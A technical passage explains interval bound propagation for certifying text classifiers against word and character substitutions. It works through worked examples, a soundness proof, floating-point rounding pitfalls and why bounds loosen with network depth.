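Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove the corresponding result for inputs that each range over an interval or a box. The hull of all inputs with at most $t$ changes is exactly the intersection of the full box with a region stretched by $t$ around the original input. Bounding a score over this intersection gives a tighter bound than computing a bound for each region and keeping the smaller one. In the second row of the table, the smaller bound is 0.9, while the maximum over the intersection is 0.8.

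They illustrate the difference with a small network that has three inputs between −1 and 1, of which two may change. Its first unit has the value 3.95 on the original input, and changing each of the three inputs separately can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The exact minimum is −10.6, the box gives −12, and the stretched region gives −19.15 because it counts the drop of 11.55 twice. The network's output has to stay at or above zero, and only the exact calculation proves that it does, with a lower bound of 0.05.

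### Each unit spends the budget separately

Even exact bounds on the first layer would not preserve the limit of $\delta$ word changes in later layers. Each unit's interval allows for the changes that most affect that unit. The next layer combines these intervals as though all the worst cases could occur together, although they may require far more than $\delta$ changes in total.

Reversing the order of the operations on the four-word text makes the first layer compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ separately for each word and the second layer average the four results. With a budget of two, the lowest average over the permitted texts is still 0.75. But the stretched "fine" corner at $(-1,0)$ gives every first-layer unit a lower bound of zero, so the lower bound on the average is also zero. Exact first-layer bounds would raise it only to 0.5, the average when all four words change.

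The networks that Huang and colleagues tested have this structure, with a convolution followed by a ReLU and an average over the whole text. Their published formulas take the minimum and maximum over corners after the first layer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes the method differently. In its description, each text with a single change runs through the network up to and including the pooling layer, which does the averaging, and the intervals start there. For $\delta = 1$ this is sound, because those are all the permitted texts, and the bounds after the average still reflect the limit of one change. For larger budgets the corner argument doesn't justify the method, because an average of ReLU units can reach its minimum over the simplex between the corners.

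### The exact answer for a linear bound

To keep the limit on changed words in force at the output, one could write the final score as a function of the input words and apply the limit only once. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) do this with linear bounds in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their method bounds the network's output above and below by affine functions of the word vectors, which hold for every permitted text. It then minimizes the lower function, $b + \sum_i a_i^\top v_i$, over all texts with at most $\delta$ changes.

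They solve this by dynamic programming, which builds the answer one position at a time. Let $G_{i,j}$ be the lowest value of $b$ plus the first $i$ terms when exactly $j$ of the first $i$ words are substitutes. Either the word at position $i$ stays, in which case all $j$ changes came earlier, or it changes, in which case $j-1$ came earlier:

$$G_{i,j} = \min\Big( G_{i-1,j} + a_i^\top \phi(x_i),\;\; G_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w \ne x_i} a_i^\top \phi(w) \Big),$$

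where $w$ ranges over $S(x,i)$. With no changes, $G_{i,0}$ is the sum for the original words plus $b$. Entries with more changes than words count as infinite. The lower bound for a text of $L$ words is the smallest of $G_{L,0}, \dots, G_{L,\delta}$, and replacing minima with maxima gives the upper bound.

With gains of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at three positions, the version with maxima finds after the first position that one change gains 0.5. After the second, the best single change still gains 0.5, and two changes gain 0.8. Making the second change at the third position would give 0.6, so the best total for two changes stays at 0.8. The table has $L(\delta+1)$ entries, or 820 for a text of 205 characters and a budget of three. Because the choices at different positions don't interact, one can also sort the gains and add the $\delta$ largest, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen do for images. The same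 calculation would give exact bounds for the first layer of IBP, where every unit is affine before its activation.

The bounds are exact only for the affine function, which may itself be a poor bound on the network. In that case, treating the budget exactly doesn't help much. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen let an attacker change any one pixel, their exact input bounds let them prove robustness for 94 of the 97 robust images on one handwritten-digit network. They proved it for none of 94 on a large convolutional network for the same digits, and for none on two harder sets of images. The comparison with text is loose because a pixel can change by much more than a synonym changes a word vector.

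Xu and colleagues tested budgets of one to six word changes on SST. For an ordinarily trained Transformer (a network built from attention layers), the most precise linear bounds certified 65.0% of test sentences with one change, 44.5% with three and 38.7% with six. IBP certified 0.6% at every budget, as expected, because its box does not depend on the budget. For an ordinarily trained LSTM (a type of recurrent network), the same linear bounds certified no sentences, even with one change.

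After certified training, the budget made much less difference. A Transformer trained with IBP had a certified accuracy of 76.9% at every budget from one to six. Training with linear bounds and a budget of six raised this to 77.4%, again with no visible decline at larger test budgets. For a Transformer trained on a different schedule that concentrated on single changes, certified accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.9% as the test budget grew. Accounting carefully for the budget therefore helps most when a network has not been trained to ignore substitutions.

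### The experiments of 2019

Huang and colleagues tested the simplex on SST and on AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes. Each network had one convolutional layer with 100 filters, followed by averaging and either one linear layer or a few fully connected ones. For word substitutions, they used synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept only those with the same part of speech. For typing errors, they allowed one neighbouring key per letter. They trained with $\delta = 3$, tested budgets from one to six, and repeated the word-level tests with counter-fitted vectors.

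They checked the results for small budgets by enumeration. The table completes the earlier counts for the test sentence with the most variants, and these counts include the original text.

| Data | At most one change | At most two | At most three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | not enumerated |

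The first column also gives the maximum number of corners the simplex needs for any budget. The missing entry, for the article with 721 replaceable letters, would be about 62 million. Even the short sentence "you've seen them a million times", which has 26 letters, gives 27 corners but 2,951 altered texts with up to three typos. Enumerating these texts turned up one that HotFlip had missed, where changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

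The next table gives ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy, which Huang and colleagues measured by trying every variant. The budget is three substitutions on SST and two on AG News.

| Training | SST, characters | SST, words | AG News, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% / 10.3% | 84.8% / 69.8% | 89.5% / 65.1% |
| Random substitutions added | 79.8% / 13.7% | 85.4% / 71.6% | 88.4% / 72.0% |
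| Attacked examples added | 79.0% / 25.8% | 85.0% / 74.6% | 90.5% / 81.6% |
| IBP with the simplex | 74.2% / 73.1% | 81.7% / 76.5% | 87.6% / 87.1% |

For typing errors on SST, IBP training nearly triples the robust accuracy of adversarial training and loses about five points of ordinary accuracy. The case for IBP training is much weaker for synonyms. It gains 1.9 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training but loses 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy, and one can check all 5,136 variants anyway.

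These robust accuracies come from enumeration, so they do not depend on how tight the IBP bounds are. Huang and colleagues report that IBP certifies nearly as many sentences as enumeration does for the models trained with IBP, but that its bounds are very loose for the other models.

They count two forward passes per certificate, while enumeration needs one for every text. That count excludes the extra work in the first layer, which has to process every corner. The extra work is modest when there are 206 corners and each differs from the original in one character.

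Processing the single-edit texts takes up most of the computation when the attacker has more options. Abad Rocamora and colleagues let the attacker replace a character with any other, insert one or delete one, so a single edit can produce up to 33,742 texts on SST and 85,686 on AG News. Their version of the method runs every one of these texts through the network up to the pooling layer, which is most of the way in such a shallow network. On SST, this took 2.88 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.27 seconds for enumeration, and certified 33.9% of sentences when 39.7% were actually robust. They also could not stretch the region for single edits to cover two, because an insertion or deletion shifts all the characters after it, and the displacements of separate edits no longer add up.

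## Carrying the intervals through the network, and why the certificate is sound

A neural network computes its output with simple operations: multiplications by fixed weights, additions, activation functions and, in some text models, products of computed values and softmaxes. IBP replaces each operation with a rule that takes intervals and returns an interval. That interval must contain every result the operation can give for numbers inside the input intervals.

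### Affine layers and activation functions

An affine unit computes $a^\top x + b$ from inputs $x_j$ that lie in intervals $[\ell_j, u_j]$. The output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. Swapping the bounds gives the lowest output.

Instead of sorting the weights by sign, one can describe each interval by its centre $\mu_j = (\ell_j + u_j)/2$ and its radius $r_j = (u_j - \ell_j)/2$. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$, the new centres and radii are

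$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The bounds on the layer's units are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$.

Each input is $x_j = \mu_j + d_j$, where $d_j$ lies between $-r_j$ and $r_j$, so unit $i$ equals its centre plus $\sum_j W_{ij} d_j$. This sum reaches its maximum, $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j$, when $d_j = r_j$ for every positive weight and $d_j = -r_j$ for every negative one. The rule therefore gives the exact range of each unit over the input box.

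Propagating an interval through an affine layer takes two matrix products, one with $W$ for the centre and one with $|W|$ for the radius, where an ordinary run takes one. The same method covers convolutions and averages, since both are affine. Because the radius uses $|W|$, weights with opposite signs can't cancel there as they can in the centre, which is one reason the bounds loosen over many layers.

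Activation functions are easier to handle because many of them, including the ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, never decrease as their input grows. Such a function $\sigma$ maps an input in $[\ell, u]$ to an output in $[\sigma(\ell), \sigma(u)]$. The GELU, a common activation in Transformers, dips slightly below zero before it rises. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that intervals still take little computation for such a function if it has only finitely many rising and falling pieces. It is enough to evaluate the function at the two ends of the interval and at any turning point between them.

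### The three words, from input to output

These two rules are enough to finish the example with "good" at $(1,1)$, "great" at $(2,2)$ and "fine" at $(0,0.5)$. Let the network have two hidden units and one output, with a positive output meaning "positive":

$$h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad s = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - 0.6.$$

| Word | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $s$ |
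|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| "great" | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| "fine" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

All three outputs are positive, so the prediction is robust. IBP has to prove this without trying the words one by one.

The box $[0,2] \times [0.5,2]$ has centre $(1, 1.25)$ and radius $(1, 0.75)$. Before the ReLU, the first unit has centre $1 - 1.25 + 1 = 0.75$ and radius $1 + 0.75 = 1.75$, so its interval is $[-1, 2.5]$. The second has centre 2.25 and the same radius, so its interval is $[0.5, 4]$. The ReLU turns the first interval into $[0, 2.5]$ and leaves the second unchanged. At the output, the lower bound is $0 + 0.25 - 0.6 = -0.35$ and the upper bound is $2.5 + 2 - 0.6 = 3.9$. This interval contains negative numbers, so IBP gives no certificate.

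Half of the lost precision comes from the box. The network's lowest output in the box is −0.1, at $(0,1)$, so even an exact calculation over the box would fail. IBP's lower bound is a further 0.25 below that because it combines $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 0.5$, a pair of values that no single input produces. The second unit equals 0.5 only at $(0, 0.5)$, where the first unit is also 0.5.

We can instead take the bounds after the first layer. For a one-word text, the learned word layer of Jia and colleagues and the corner bounds of Huang and colleagues both do this. From the table, $h_1 \in [0.5, 1]$ and $h_2 \in [0.5, 4]$, so the output lies between $0.5 + 0.25 - 0.6 = 0.15$ and $1 + 2 - 0.6 = 2.4$. The lower bound is positive, so IBP certifies the prediction. The output interval is exact in this example because "fine" gives the lowest value of both hidden units and "great" gives the highest.

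### Products, dot products and softmax

Gowal and colleagues had already worked out the rules for affine layers and monotone activations for image classifiers, and the same rules cover feedforward and convolutional text models. LSTMs and attention layers also multiply quantities that both depend on the text, so Jia and colleagues added rules for products, dot products and the softmax.

Suppose that $p$ lies in $[\ell_p, u_p]$ and $q$ lies in $[\ell_q, u_q]$. The extremes of $pq$ are among the four products of the end points:

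$$C = \{\ell_p \ell_q,\; \ell_p u_q,\; u_p \ell_q,\; u_p u_q\}, \qquad pq \in [\min C, \max C].$$

For any fixed $q$, the product $pq$ is linear in $p$, so its extremes occur at $\ell_p$ or $u_p$. With $p$ fixed at either endpoint, the product is linear in $q$, so its extremes occur at $\ell_q$ or $u_q$. The largest of these four products depends on the signs of the endpoints, so we have to check all four.

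An LSTM uses such products to control its memory. At each word it computes a new memory state

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ to add. The gates come from a sigmoid and lie between 0 and 1. If one coordinate of the forget gate lies in $[0.2, 0.9]$ and the old memory in $[-1, 2]$, the four products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the retained memory lies in $[-0.9, 1.8]$. If the new content contributes something in $[-0.1, 0.3]$, the new state lies in $[-1, 2.1]$. The affine and activation rules handle the rest of the cell, and IBP repeats the calculation for every word in the text.

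The product rule is exact only when the two factors vary independently. Multiplying a number in $[-1,1]$ by itself gives a number in $[0,1]$, but the rule returns $[-1,1]$, which is loose but still correct because it contains $[0,1]$.

Attention layers use a dot product $p^\top q$ to score how relevant one word is to another. Both vectors can depend on the text, whereas an affine layer's weights are fixed. The dot product is a sum of products, so one bounds each product by the four-corner rule, then adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. In the attention model that Jia and colleagues tested on SNLI, the scores compare premise words with hypothesis words. Only the hypothesis may change, so one vector in each dot product is fixed, and the four-corner rule gives the same bounds as the affine rule.

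The softmax then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive weights that sum to one. The weight of word $c$ is

$$\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{z_j - z_c}}.$$

The right-hand form shows that the weight rises with the word's own score and falls with every other score. It is therefore highest when the word's own score is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds:

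$$\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Swapping $u$ and $\ell$ gives the lower bound. Each bound is exact for a single weight, but together they allow weights that do not sum to one. With three words whose scores all lie in $[0,1]$, each weight lies between about 0.155 and 0.576. The intervals passed to the next layer therefore include the case where all three weights are 0.576, for a total of 1.73.

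Large scores can cause overflow, because $e^{89}$ is already too big for a 32-bit floating-point number. Jia and colleagues therefore work with the logarithm of the softmax and subtract the largest score before taking exponentials. To bound all the weights together, they compute $\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$ once and then add $e^{u_c} - e^{\ell_c}$ for each word $c$. Subtracting directly loses most of the accurate digits when $u_c$ and $\ell_c$ are close, so they compute the difference with one of two library functions, depending on whether $u_c - \ell_c$ exceeds $\log 2$.

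### Deciding from the last layer

With a single output, as in the three-word example, the prediction holds if the lower bound is positive. With several classes, the lower bound on the margin $s_y - s_k$ must be positive for every wrong class $k$.

Huang and colleagues bound each logit separately. They set the correct class's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound, then check whether the correct class still has the highest logit. This is sound, but it assumes that the worst cases for the correct logit and a competing logit can occur together, although both depend on the same hidden units and a change that lowers one often lowers the other.

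Let the last layer compute $s_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$. The margin is then itself an affine function of the hidden units:

$$s_y - s_k = (w_y - w_k)^\top h + (b_y - b_k).$$

Applying the affine rule to this function gives a radius of $\sum_j |w_{yj} - w_{kj}|\, r_j$. Bounding the logits separately gives a radius of $\sum_j (|w_{yj}| + |w_{kj}|)\, r_j$ around the same centre. Since $|a - b| \le |a| + |b|$, the first bound is never looser. It is strictly tighter whenever some hidden unit with $r_j > 0$ has nonzero weights of the same sign in both classes.

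Suppose the network of the three-word example had two logits, $h_1 + h_2$ for "positive" and $0.5\,h_2 + 0.6$ for "negative", whose difference is the same output $s$ as before. With the hidden units in $[0.5, 1]$ and $[0.5, 4]$, the positive logit lies in $[1, 5]$ and the negative one in $[0.85, 2.6]$. Subtracting the bounds gives a lowest margin of $1 - 2.6 = -1.6$, so the certificate fails. Bounding $s$ directly gives a lowest margin of 0.15. The two results differ by 1.75 because the separate bounds use $h_2 = 0.5$ in the positive logit and $h_2 = 4$ in the negative one.

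Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, express the subtraction as one more affine layer after the logits. In exact calculations, the placement of the subtraction doesn't matter. For IBP, this layer must be merged with the network's last layer, because otherwise IBP computes a separate interval for each logit before subtracting. Merging adds almost no computation, since it only replaces the weights of each wrong class with a difference of weights.

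### The proof

Any network that runs the same operations on every permitted text is a computation graph, in which each node computes one number from the nodes that feed it. Number the nodes so that each comes after the nodes it depends on. For a text $\tilde{x}$, let $g^n(\tilde{x})$ be the value at node $n$, and let $[\ell^n, u^n]$ be the interval that IBP computes there. The claim is that

$$\ell^n \le g^n(\tilde{x}) \le u^n \quad \text{for every node } n \text{ and every } \tilde{x} \in B(x).$$

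Each input node holds one coordinate of one word vector. In a permitted text, the word at position $i$ belongs to $S(x,i)$, so the $j$-th coordinate of its vector lies between the minimum and maximum of that coordinate over $S(x,i)$, which are the bounds of the box.

For any other node $n$, suppose the claim holds for every node that feeds it, and take any permitted text $\tilde{x}$. The numbers that enter node $n$ for $\tilde{x}$ then lie in their intervals. The rule for node $n$ returns an interval that contains the result for every choice of numbers from those intervals. Since $g^n(\tilde{x})$ is the result for one such choice, it lies in the returned interval, and the claim holds for node $n$.

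By induction, it holds at every node, including the nodes that compute the margins. If the lower bound on the margin is positive for every wrong class, then every permitted text has a positive margin over every wrong class, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. IBP is therefore sound. $\blacksquare$

The induction follows one text at a time, so the certificate is sound even though the rules ignore how values at different nodes depend on each other. Ignoring these dependencies adds combinations of values that can't occur but never removes one that can. The same argument works if we compute bounds after the first layer by running that layer on the words or on the corners of a simplex. The induction then starts at the first-layer units, whose bounds hold by the corner argument.

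The proof requires the network to use the same computation graph for every permitted text. An LSTM's graph grows with the length of the text, but substituting words doesn't change the length. If the attacker could insert or delete words, different texts would need different graphs.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, explain soundness through composition. If two interval rules each return a box containing every possible result of their operation, then applying one after the other does the same for the combined operation. They build ReLU networks from a few elementary steps, such as adding two numbers, multiplying by a constant and copying a number for use in two places. On a box, every step except copying has an exact interval rule. Copying $x \in [0,1]$ produces pairs $(x,x)$ on a diagonal line, but the interval rule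 returns the whole square. IBP therefore loses precision when several units use the same number, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ do with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the three-word example.

### When the certificate fails

A verifier can answer that a property holds, that it doesn't hold, or that the answer is unknown. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it confirms every property that is true. IBP is sound but not complete. For a text that the classifier labels correctly, it can only answer "certified" or "unknown". It can never show that such a text is vulnerable, because a negative lower bound may come from a combination of values that no permitted text produces. (If the upper bound on the margin is negative, IBP has proved that the classifier gets every permitted text wrong, but then it also gets the original wrong.)

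In the three-word example, IBP failed when it started from the box but succeeded on the same network and words when it took bounds one layer later. Mirman and colleagues give another example, a small network with one input. IBP returns the output range $[-1,1]$ for each of the intervals $[-3,-1]$, $[-1,1]$ and $[1,3]$, although the actual outputs are separate enough for the network to be robust.

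They also prove that better training can't remove this weakness altogether. The proof uses three points on a line. The network must keep the right label over an interval around each point, and the intervals may grow until neighbouring ones almost touch. A network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement, but no ReLU network of any shape meets it in a way that IBP can fully prove.

"Unknown" can be the most common answer. Jia and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence, on SNLI data augmented with random substitutions. IBP certified 7.7% of the test pairs, while 68.5% withstood the genetic attack. For the 60.8% that withstood the attack but were not certified, there was neither a proof nor a counterexample. One can try to settle such cases with a stronger attack, with more precise methods such as linear or zonotope bounds, or by enumerating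 the variants if there are few enough.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate for $x$ covers only the texts in $B(x)$. The substitution lists are defined for the original text, so a certificate for a review containing "good" covers the version with "great", but not every synonym of "great". Covering all the substitutions for the version with "great" requires a separate certificate, computed from that version's lists.

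The certificate also depends on how the text is prepared. On film reviews, Jia and colleagues delete every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors before the text reaches the network. The attacker can't replace words outside that vocabulary, so a network could otherwise reach a high certified accuracy by basing its predictions on them. The certificate applies to the network combined with the deletion step, and it may not hold for the same network run on complete reviews. It also doesn't cover an attacker who misspells "terrible" so that the deletion step removes it.

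Finally, the proof uses exact real numbers, whereas computers round.

### Rounding errors

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and rounds every result to fit. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding affects a certificate both when the verifier calculates the bounds and when the network classifies an input.

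The standard solution to the first problem is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as *Learn and Verify* (2026) explains. The computed interval is then slightly wider than the exact one and still contains the true result. The IEEE 754 floating-point standard includes both rounding modes.

Outward rounding keeps the certificate sound for the exact network, but the deployed network rounds too, and its results depend on the order of its additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ calculated from left to right gives 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. The order can change with the software library, the graphics processor and the batch size. Szász and colleagues prove that the intervals from IBP with outward rounding always contain the exact result. The intervals are also guaranteed to contain the deployed network's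 result if IBP adds in the same order as that network. If the order is unknown, they show that the deployed result can fall outside the interval.

Hwang and colleagues instead compute the intervals with ordinary rounding to the nearest number, as the network does. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the intervals contain every output that the floating-point network can produce, provided the analysis performs the same operations as the network in the same sequence. The centre-and-radius form doesn't meet this condition because it adds different numbers from those the network adds.

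Whether rounding produces false certificates in practice depends on how precise the verifier is. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be complete. (This is Kai Jia, not the Robin Jia who worked on text.) They dimmed images until MIPVerify could only just certify them as robust, then searched for tiny changes that would flip the prediction. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tested with five ways of running the network). They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, on the handwritten digits. It certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify predictions so close to the limit of robustness.

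That protection disappears if an attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN's certificates were false. Murray found the same pattern with a verifier that bounds how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found no false certificates on test images at the usual perturbation sizes. He then added a bias of a million to each unit in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The changes cancel in exact arithmetic, apart from a small effect on which units are active, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but Murray found counterexamples to 24 of the 9,549 certificates. On the hardest of the three image sets, the same change invalidated 7.9% of the certificates.

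Szász and colleagues gave a network hidden backdoors that switch on only with a particular arithmetic precision or order of additions. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten verifier configurations, including MIPVerify, which uses IBP for its initial bounds. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of those that depended on order.

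None of these experiments used word substitutions, where accidental errors seem less likely. Jia and Rinard adjusted inputs in the seventh decimal place, which an attacker who chooses from a list of words can't do. Certified lower bounds also tend to be well above zero. The bound of 0.15 in the three-word example is more than a million times the rounding error of a single 32-bit operation on numbers near 1. One could therefore require the lower bound to exceed a small threshold instead of zero. This is reasonable for a network one has trained oneself, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing for a network from an untrusted source, whose designer can enlarge the rounding errors at will.

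A guarantee needs a proven limit on the rounding error, and allowing for that error can leave fewer inputs certified. In 64-bit arithmetic, Murray's method lost no certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, it kept at least 98.3% of its verified accuracy on four of five image models and 76.6% on the fifth. GPUPoly, which computes linear bounds for every unit and adds an allowance for rounding at each product, kept 99.6% on one model but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four, even in a version that undercounted the rounding. Neither method certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. Every sum of weights times activations is then a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple removes the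 error, so the verifier and the network work with the same numbers.

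## Why the bounds loosen with depth

The intervals can widen enormously over many layers because IBP encloses each layer's possible outputs in a new box. This happens even in exact arithmetic, and rounding widens the intervals only slightly more.

### Two units that depend on the same word

For any number $x$ in $[0,1]$, the difference $x - x$ is zero, but interval arithmetic gives $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$ because the subtraction rule does not account for both intervals describing the same number. Mathematicians call this the dependency problem.

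A network seldom subtracts a number from itself directly, but it can do so over two layers. Take the box $[0,2] \times [0.5,2]$ around "good", "great" and "fine", and let the first layer compute

$$u = x_1 + x_2, \qquad v = x_1 - x_2.$$

IBP gives $u \in [0.5, 4]$ and $v \in [-2, 1.5]$. If the next layer adds the two units, the sum is $u + v = 2x_1$, which lies in $[0,4]$ because the $x_2$ terms cancel. IBP adds the intervals instead and gets $[-1.5, 5.5]$. The sum could reach 5.5 only if $x_2$ equaled 2 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second.

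The affine rule is exact for each layer, so the error comes from the box between the layers. This box contains the pair $u = 4$, $v = 1.5$, although $u$ equals 4 only at $(2,2)$, where $v$ is zero. A network with a single affine layer has no intermediate box, so it avoids this error. In a deeper text classifier, many units depend on the same words, so similar errors can arise at every layer.

### How much linear layers lose

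The loss is easiest to calculate for a deep linear network, which consists of weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ with no activation functions between them. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the smallest box that contains all the network's outputs with the box that IBP computes. Both have the same centre. If $r_0$ lists the radii of the input box, the output radii are

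$$r^{\text{exact}} = |W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\, r_0, \qquad r^{\text{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\, r_0.$$

Both formulas follow from the affine rule. A linear network is equivalent to a single layer whose matrix is the product of the layers' matrices, and the affine rule is exact for one layer, which gives the first formula. Applying the rule layer by layer gives the second.

The only difference is when one takes absolute values. With two layers, the effect of input $j$ on output $i$ is a sum over the hidden units $k$ that connect them:

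$$\Big|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik} (W_1)_{kj}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_k \big|(W_2)_{ik} (W_1)_{kj}\big|.$$

Each term corresponds to one path through the network. Positive and negative paths cancel on the left side, where the absolute value is taken after summing, but not on the right side, which sums the absolute value of each path. The number of paths grows quickly with depth, since a network with $L$ layers of $d$ units each has $d^{L-1}$ paths from one input to one output.

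The two sides are equal only if all the nonzero paths between a given input and output have the same sign. Non-negative weights would guarantee this, but they severely limit what a network can compute. Some networks with mixed signs also meet the condition, but it is strict. Mao and colleagues show that if two layers with no zero weights combine into a $d \times d$ matrix with no zero entries, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. For a $100 \times 100$ matrix, only 199 of the 10,000 signs can be chosen freely.

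Mao and colleagues define the tightness $\tau$ as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. A value of 1 means that IBP loses no precision once it has the input box, and a value near zero means that its intervals are far too wide. Drawing the input box around the words can lose further precision, which $\tau$ does not measure.

The two units $u$ and $v$ form a layer with the matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

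Suppose every layer of a network uses this matrix and both inputs have radius 1. Applying $H$ twice doubles each coordinate, so the exact radius is $2^{k/2}$ after an even number $k$ of layers. The matrix $|H|$ contains only ones, so the IBP radius doubles at every layer and reaches $2^k$. The tightness is therefore $\tau = 2^{-k/2}$.

| Layers | Exact radius | IBP radius | Tightness $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
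| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 1/32 |

The first layer turns the square $[-1,1]^2$ into a diamond with corners at $(\pm 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 2)$. The smallest box around the diamond is $[-2,2]^2$, which has twice its area. The second layer turns the diamond into exactly this square. But IBP applies the second layer to the box instead of the diamond, gets a diamond with corners at $(\pm 4, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 4)$, and encloses it in $[-4,4]^2$.

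Suppose the first input ranges over $[a-1, a+1]$ and the prediction is "positive" when the first output is above zero. After ten layers, that output equals $32x_1$, so the prediction is "positive" for every input in the box if $a$ is greater than 1. IBP's lower bound on the output is $32a - 1024$, so IBP can certify the prediction only if $a$ is greater than 32.

Smaller weights don't solve the problem. Halving every entry of $H$ keeps the IBP radius at 1 through all ten layers, but it also shrinks the output to $x_1/32$. The lower bound is then $a/32 - 1$, so $a$ still has to exceed 32. Mao and colleagues make the same point about an initialization method by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, which scales the starting weights so that interval widths stay constant from layer to layer. In networks initialized this way, the loss computed from the IBP bounds hardly changed with depth or width, while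 $\tau$ fell by orders of magnitude. The bounds can therefore be very loose even when the loss is stable at the start of training.

### Random weights

The matrix $H$ is a convenient example, but networks usually start from random weights. Mao and colleagues calculate the tightness of two linear layers whose weights are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. If $d$ is the number of units between the layers, the ratio of the average exact radius to the average IBP radius is

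$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\big)}{d\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The square root comes from adding numbers with random signs. Each of the $d$ paths between an input and an output contributes a product of two random weights. If the weights have variance 1, the average absolute value of such a product is $2/\pi$, so the IBP radius grows in proportion to $2d/\pi$. In the exact radius, positive and negative products largely cancel, so the absolute value of their sum averages only about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$. The ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius is therefore about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$. A different variance scales both radii equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

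With 500 units between the layers, the tightness $\tau$ is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is on average about 18 times as wide as the exact one. Quadrupling the number of units halves $\tau$.

Adding layers is much worse. For a network with $L$ layers whose narrowest internal layer has $d_{\min}$ units, Mao and colleagues prove that

$$\tau \le \tau(d_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor},$$

where $\lfloor L/2 \rfloor$ is half the number of layers, rounded down. The proof groups the layers into pairs, and each pair multiplies the tightness by at most $\tau(d_{\min})$. For ten layers of width 500, the bound is $0.056^5$, or about $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The average IBP interval is then at least 1.8 million times as wide as the average exact one.

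In a 2026 revision of the paper, Mao and colleagues report that they formalized all its theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes a mistake in the derivations unlikely, but it doesn't establish how closely a trained classifier resembles a random linear network.

### What carries over to ReLU networks

If a classifier had no activation functions, one could multiply its matrices together and apply IBP to a single layer. ReLUs prevent this, but they don't restore the lost cancellation. A ReLU leaves its input interval unchanged if the whole interval lies above zero, and always outputs zero if the whole interval lies below. If every ReLU is in one of these two states, the network is affine over the entire input box, and the radius formulas apply once one removes the inactive units.

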